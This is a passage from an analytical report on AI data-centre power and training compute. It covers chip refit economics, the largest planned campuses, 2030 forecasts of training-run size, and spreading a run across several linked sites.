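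Suppose instead that it replaces the chips on a quarter of its power at the start of each year from 2027. By 2030, each quarter has chips from a different year. At the middle rate, the average computation per watt, relative to 2026, is:

(1.25 + 1.25² + 1.25³ + 1.25⁴) ÷ 4 = 1.80

| Annual efficiency growth | Rubins kept | A quarter refitted each year | Whole site refitted in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
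| 10% | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁸ | 2.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 25% | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 2.8 × 10²⁸ | 3.8 × 10²⁸ |
| 40% | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 3.8 × 10²⁸ | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |

Gradual refitting delivers less training in 2030 but more in the years before. At the middle rate, the two schedules' total training from 2027 to 2030 differs by about 1%, so the choice depends on whether the developer wants one very large run at the end or more computation earlier. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power for servers and networks, each year's refit would cost about $5.4 billion.

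A run across all four generations also has to divide its work unevenly. If every quarter of the site got the same amount, the newer chips would sit idle until the oldest ones finished, and the campus would do only 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the middle rate. Giving each group of chips a share of the data in proportion to its speed avoids most of that loss, although differences in memory size and number format make this harder. If each quarter of the site were out of service for three months during its refit, the campus would also lose about 6% of its annual computation.

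### When new chips are worth the power they free

New chips let an operator do the same work on less power. The refit pays for itself if the freed power is worth more than the chips cost. If the new chips do *g* times as much computation per watt, replacing one megawatt of old chips takes 1 ÷ *g* megawatts of new ones and frees the rest:

cost of new chips per MW ÷ g = value of power per MW × (1 − 1 ÷ g)

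A reasonable value for the power is what the operator would otherwise pay to build new capacity. In Epoch AI's capital cost figures, everything except servers and networks costs $12 million per megawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that data centre companies quote the same price. With servers and networks at $26 million per megawatt, the break-even value of *g* is 1 + 26 ÷ 12, or about 3.2.

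| Replacement | Gain per watt (g) | Cost of new chips | Value of freed power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 with Rubin | 4.5 | $5.8 million | $9.3 million |
| GB200 with Rubin | 2.6 | $10.1 million | $7.3 million |
| Rubin with a 2030 chip, middle rate | 2.4 | $10.7 million | $7.1 million |

These amounts are per megawatt of old chips, and the gains are in FP8. Replacing H100s with Rubins is clearly worthwhile if the building can support them. Replacing GB200s is worthwhile only if power is worth at least $16.6 million per megawatt. Chips reach the threshold after about five years at the middle rate, 3.4 years at the fast rate and 12 years at the slow rate.

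The threshold doesn't depend much on which cost estimate is right. Pilz and colleagues estimate that facilities cost about $10 billion per gigawatt, which raises the threshold to 3.6. The comparison leaves out what the old chips could be sold for or could earn elsewhere, which would favour a refit. It also leaves out the cost of altering the building.

Construction cost understates the value of power when new power isn't available. According to Epoch AI, American requests to connect loads of 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. An operator facing that wait might refit much earlier, because otherwise it couldn't add computation for several years.

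### What gets in the way of a refit

The hardest change is from air-cooled H100s to Rubins, which need liquid cooling. The operator has to install pipes, coolant distribution units and probably different outdoor equipment, and also change the electrical distribution. A hall laid out for 40-kilowatt racks has enough total power to replace every four or five of them with one 180-kilowatt Rubin rack, but the cables and breakers at each rack position can't deliver that much.

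Weight can be a problem in older buildings. A Vera Rubin rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes and covers perhaps 0.7 square metres, so the floor beneath it has to carry roughly 2.5 tonnes per square metre. Spreading the racks out reduces the average load on the building but not the load under each rack.

Moving from Blackwell to Rubin is much easier. In its datasheet, NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin rack as a drop-in for existing liquid-cooled data centres. The company also says that the rack has the same footprint as earlier ones and that racks of this design share the same power, cooling and mechanical envelopes. The new rack comes with the liquid-cooled busbar inside, so the operator doesn't have to fit one to an old rack.

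Racks that share an envelope can still draw different amounts of power, though. A hall with 100 GB200 racks at 132 kilowatts each has 13.2 megawatts. That is enough for 73 Vera Rubin racks at the lower power setting or 58 at the higher one, leaving 27 or 42 positions empty. The cables to each occupied position would have to carry 36% or 72% more power, so an operator that sized them for exactly 132 kilowatts would have to replace them first.

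Installing Kyber racks would be another large step, because NVIDIA designed them for an 800-volt DC supply that few current halls have. Operators could delay converting their halls if most Rubin Ultra GPUs go into 72-GPU racks.

### What operators have done with old chips

Colossus 1, the xAI site in Memphis, is the clearest public case of an operator keeping its old chips. Epoch AI estimates that it had 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025 and 280,000 in May 2026. The estimate fell to 210,000 in September and October 2025 before returning to its earlier level, but there is no sign of a general refit. Replacing all the H100s and H200s with GB200s would have raised the site's capacity by about 75% on the same power. The owner, now called SpaceXAI, instead put its newer chips in a new site, Colossus 2. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1.

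Other large sites have also stayed at the same estimated capacity for long periods. Google's Papillion site, for instance, had 80,000 H100-equivalents in both August 2024 and May 2026. This evidence is weaker, because Epoch AI infers which chips most sites have from their power and owners, and might miss a replacement inside the building.

The break-even calculation predicts that companies will keep chips this young. EPRI notes that clusters are too expensive to sit idle, and that owners can give them other work when a training run ends. As the hardware at its campus for Anthropic ages, for example, Amazon may use it to train smaller models or run inference. Chips that are no longer competitive for frontier training can still earn money this way, so the first large wave of replacements may not come until the H100s are at least five years old.

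### The largest campuses now and in 2028

The one-gigawatt campus in the calculation is about the size of the largest real ones. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the largest, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, had 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Stargate Abilene had 824 megawatts, close to the 833 megawatts in the calculation.

These sites use older or less efficient chips, so they have much less computing capacity than the model Rubin campus, which has 2.6 million H100-equivalents. A million H100-equivalents can do about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation in FP8. At that rate, Abilene could do 6.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, New Carlisle 4.9 × 10²⁷ and Colossus 2, the largest by computing capacity, 8.8 × 10²⁷.

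Known Rubin sites are smaller than the model campus. NVIDIA is working on one in Japan with 27,500 GPUs, which would need about 94 megawatts with the overheads assumed here, less than a tenth of the model campus's power. Chinese sites are further behind. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's Horinger site at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

| Site | IT power, November 2026 | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
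|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | not in the top three | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | not in the top three | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | not in the top three | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Epoch AI's other list has 1,246 megawatts for Colossus 2 in late 2026, so the ranking at the top is uncertain.

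How much training a campus can deliver will depend as much on its chips as on its power. Epoch AI projects that Hyperion will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, enough for 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. It projects that New Carlisle will have 1.7 million by March 2028, less than half as many, with 18% more power. If Microsoft filled Fairwater Wisconsin entirely with Rubins, the site could perform 4.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days.

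These plans fall short of the recent trend of the single-site power record doubling every ten months. From 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, that trend would reach about 3.6 gigawatts by the second quarter of 2028, when Epoch AI expects Fairwater Wisconsin to be complete at 2.26 gigawatts. Part of the gap may be due to sites that are not yet listed, because Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started, and some sites have gone from bare land to operation in under two years. But extending the trend to mid-2030 would give a single site of about 20 gigawatts, which seems very unlikely.

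### Forecasts for 2030

The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP figure comes from Epoch AI's 2024 forecast. It starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts for 16,000 H100s, and assumes a run with 5,000 times as much computation. It also assumes a fourfold gain from better hardware, a twofold gain from FP8 and a threefold increase in duration, which together reduce the power required by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

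The Rubin campus would already match the efficiency that this forecast expected in 2030, if it reaches 35% utilisation in FP8. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on 6 gigawatts for 216 days, three times as long as Llama's 72-day run, does about 1.8 × 10¹² useful FLOP per joule of site energy. With the 2030 chips expected at the middle rate, the same 216-day run would need only 2.5 gigawatts. It would just fit in Fairwater Wisconsin, which would draw about 2.7 gigawatts at a PUE of 1.2, if Microsoft filled the site with new chips and used all of it for one run.

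EPRI's 2025 paper projects that the largest training run will draw 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 by 2030, up from about 100 megawatts in early 2025. Its model divides annual growth in training computation (4.2-fold) by annual growth in efficiency (33% to 52%) and run length (10% to 20%). The paper expresses doubt that growth at the high end is achievable, and it doesn't model limits on the power supply.

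Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Five years of growth at EPRI's rate of 4.2-fold a year would bring the largest run to 5.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Pilz and colleagues extrapolate trends in the largest supercomputer rather than the largest training run. If past trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. Its peak 16-bit performance would be 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, so at 35% utilisation it would perform 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days.

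The table gives the site power that each amount of computation would need over 100 days, with 2030 chips throughout.

| Forecast | Training FLOP | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 8.8 GW | 5.3 GW | 3.4 GW |
| EPRI's compute trend from Grok 3 | 5.2 × 10²⁹ | 23 GW | 14 GW | 8.8 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues, in BF16 | 6 × 10²⁸ | 12 GW | 7.0 GW | 4.5 GW |
| The same FLOP in FP8 | 6 × 10²⁸ | 2.7 GW | 1.6 GW | 1.0 GW |

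The 9-gigawatt extrapolation falls between the slow and middle cases in BF16. The fast BF16 figure is optimistic because that rate depends on a change of format. In FP8, 9 gigawatts would deliver 3.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the middle rate. A forecast that uses 16-bit rates can therefore get the power right and still greatly underestimate the computation.

A 100-day run is too short for EPRI's trend. A 200-day run of 5.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 12, 6.9 or 4.4 gigawatts at the three rates, all within EPRI's range of 4 to 16 gigawatts.

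Developers' demand for runs this large is less certain than their ability to power them. If training computation grew 4.2-fold a year after Grok 3, the largest runs should have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Ostrovsky's figure for recent frontier training at that time was only around 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a round number for typical runs, not the record, but the gap is too large to ignore. Ostrovsky also reports that final training runs account for less than a quarter of research computation at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

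Pilz and colleagues similarly found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. If that ratio holds, the largest single run on a one-gigawatt campus in 2030 might be closer to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP than to 4 × 10²⁸, with the rest of the capacity going to experiments, smaller models and inference.

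### Spreading a run over several sites

Linking sites removes the need to find all the power in one place. In 2025, Epoch AI worked through an example that spread 10 gigawatts over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. At 30% utilisation, the sites' 3.7 million GB200 GPUs would do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. Rubin GPUs could now do the same run in FP8 on a little under 4 gigawatts.

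Each site would hold a full copy of the model and process its own share of each batch of data. The sites would then combine their gradients before anyone updates the weights. The question is how much time this exchange adds to each step:

- The run uses 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which makes about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.
- Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the network's 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre.
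- The model has 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, sending their gradients over a link of 6 petabits per second takes about 190 milliseconds.

The exchange between sites takes roughly 220 milliseconds, or less than 5% of a training step. Even if all computation stopped during the exchange, the run would take at most five days longer. The link would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

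The batch size is the least certain part of this because Epoch AI extrapolated it from much smaller runs. Smaller batches would mean more frequent exchanges. At half the batch size, the exchanges could take up to 9% of the computing time, unless the developer paid for more bandwidth.

Companies have already split training across sites on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini models in data centres in several metropolitan areas, and EPRI reports that Google has also built linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that Microsoft and Google are building linked sites of around a gigawatt each, so ten of them could share a 10-gigawatt run.

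OpenAI's plans suggest how much power one developer might have. Epoch AI projects that the American Stargate sites together will exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. If that is site power, the sites filled with Rubins could perform 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, and 2 × 10²⁹ in 144 days with the same chips.

National supply sets a much higher limit than any one site. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast assumed that the company with the most AI power might have a third of the American total and could put 80% of that into one training run, or about 26% of the total. EPRI expects more than 50 gigawatts of American AI capacity by 2030. A 26% share would be 13 gigawatts, enough for 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days at the middle rate. This is almost exactly what EPRI's compute trend requires. The 80% share looks high, though, because developers now use little of their computation for final runs.

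Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a national project that would expand the planned campuses at Abilene and at Homer City, Pennsylvania, to 7.4 gigawatts each, using about 2% and 6% of their states' generating capacity. Either campus could perform 2.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days at the middle rate. The scenario depends on emergency government powers to requisition electricity. Without them, supplying a site of that size would be difficult, since the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts.

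Developers still have good reasons to prefer one campus. Long links add points of failure, every site needs its own permits and skilled workers, and a future training method might need more communication than the links can carry. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest sites they can and to link them only when they run out of better options, probably at around 10 gigawatts.

Linking sites does not reduce the number of chips needed. At the middle rate, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 5.3 gigawatts of site power. At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, that capacity would cost about $170 billion to build and equip, and the 13-gigawatt network would cost more than $400 billion.
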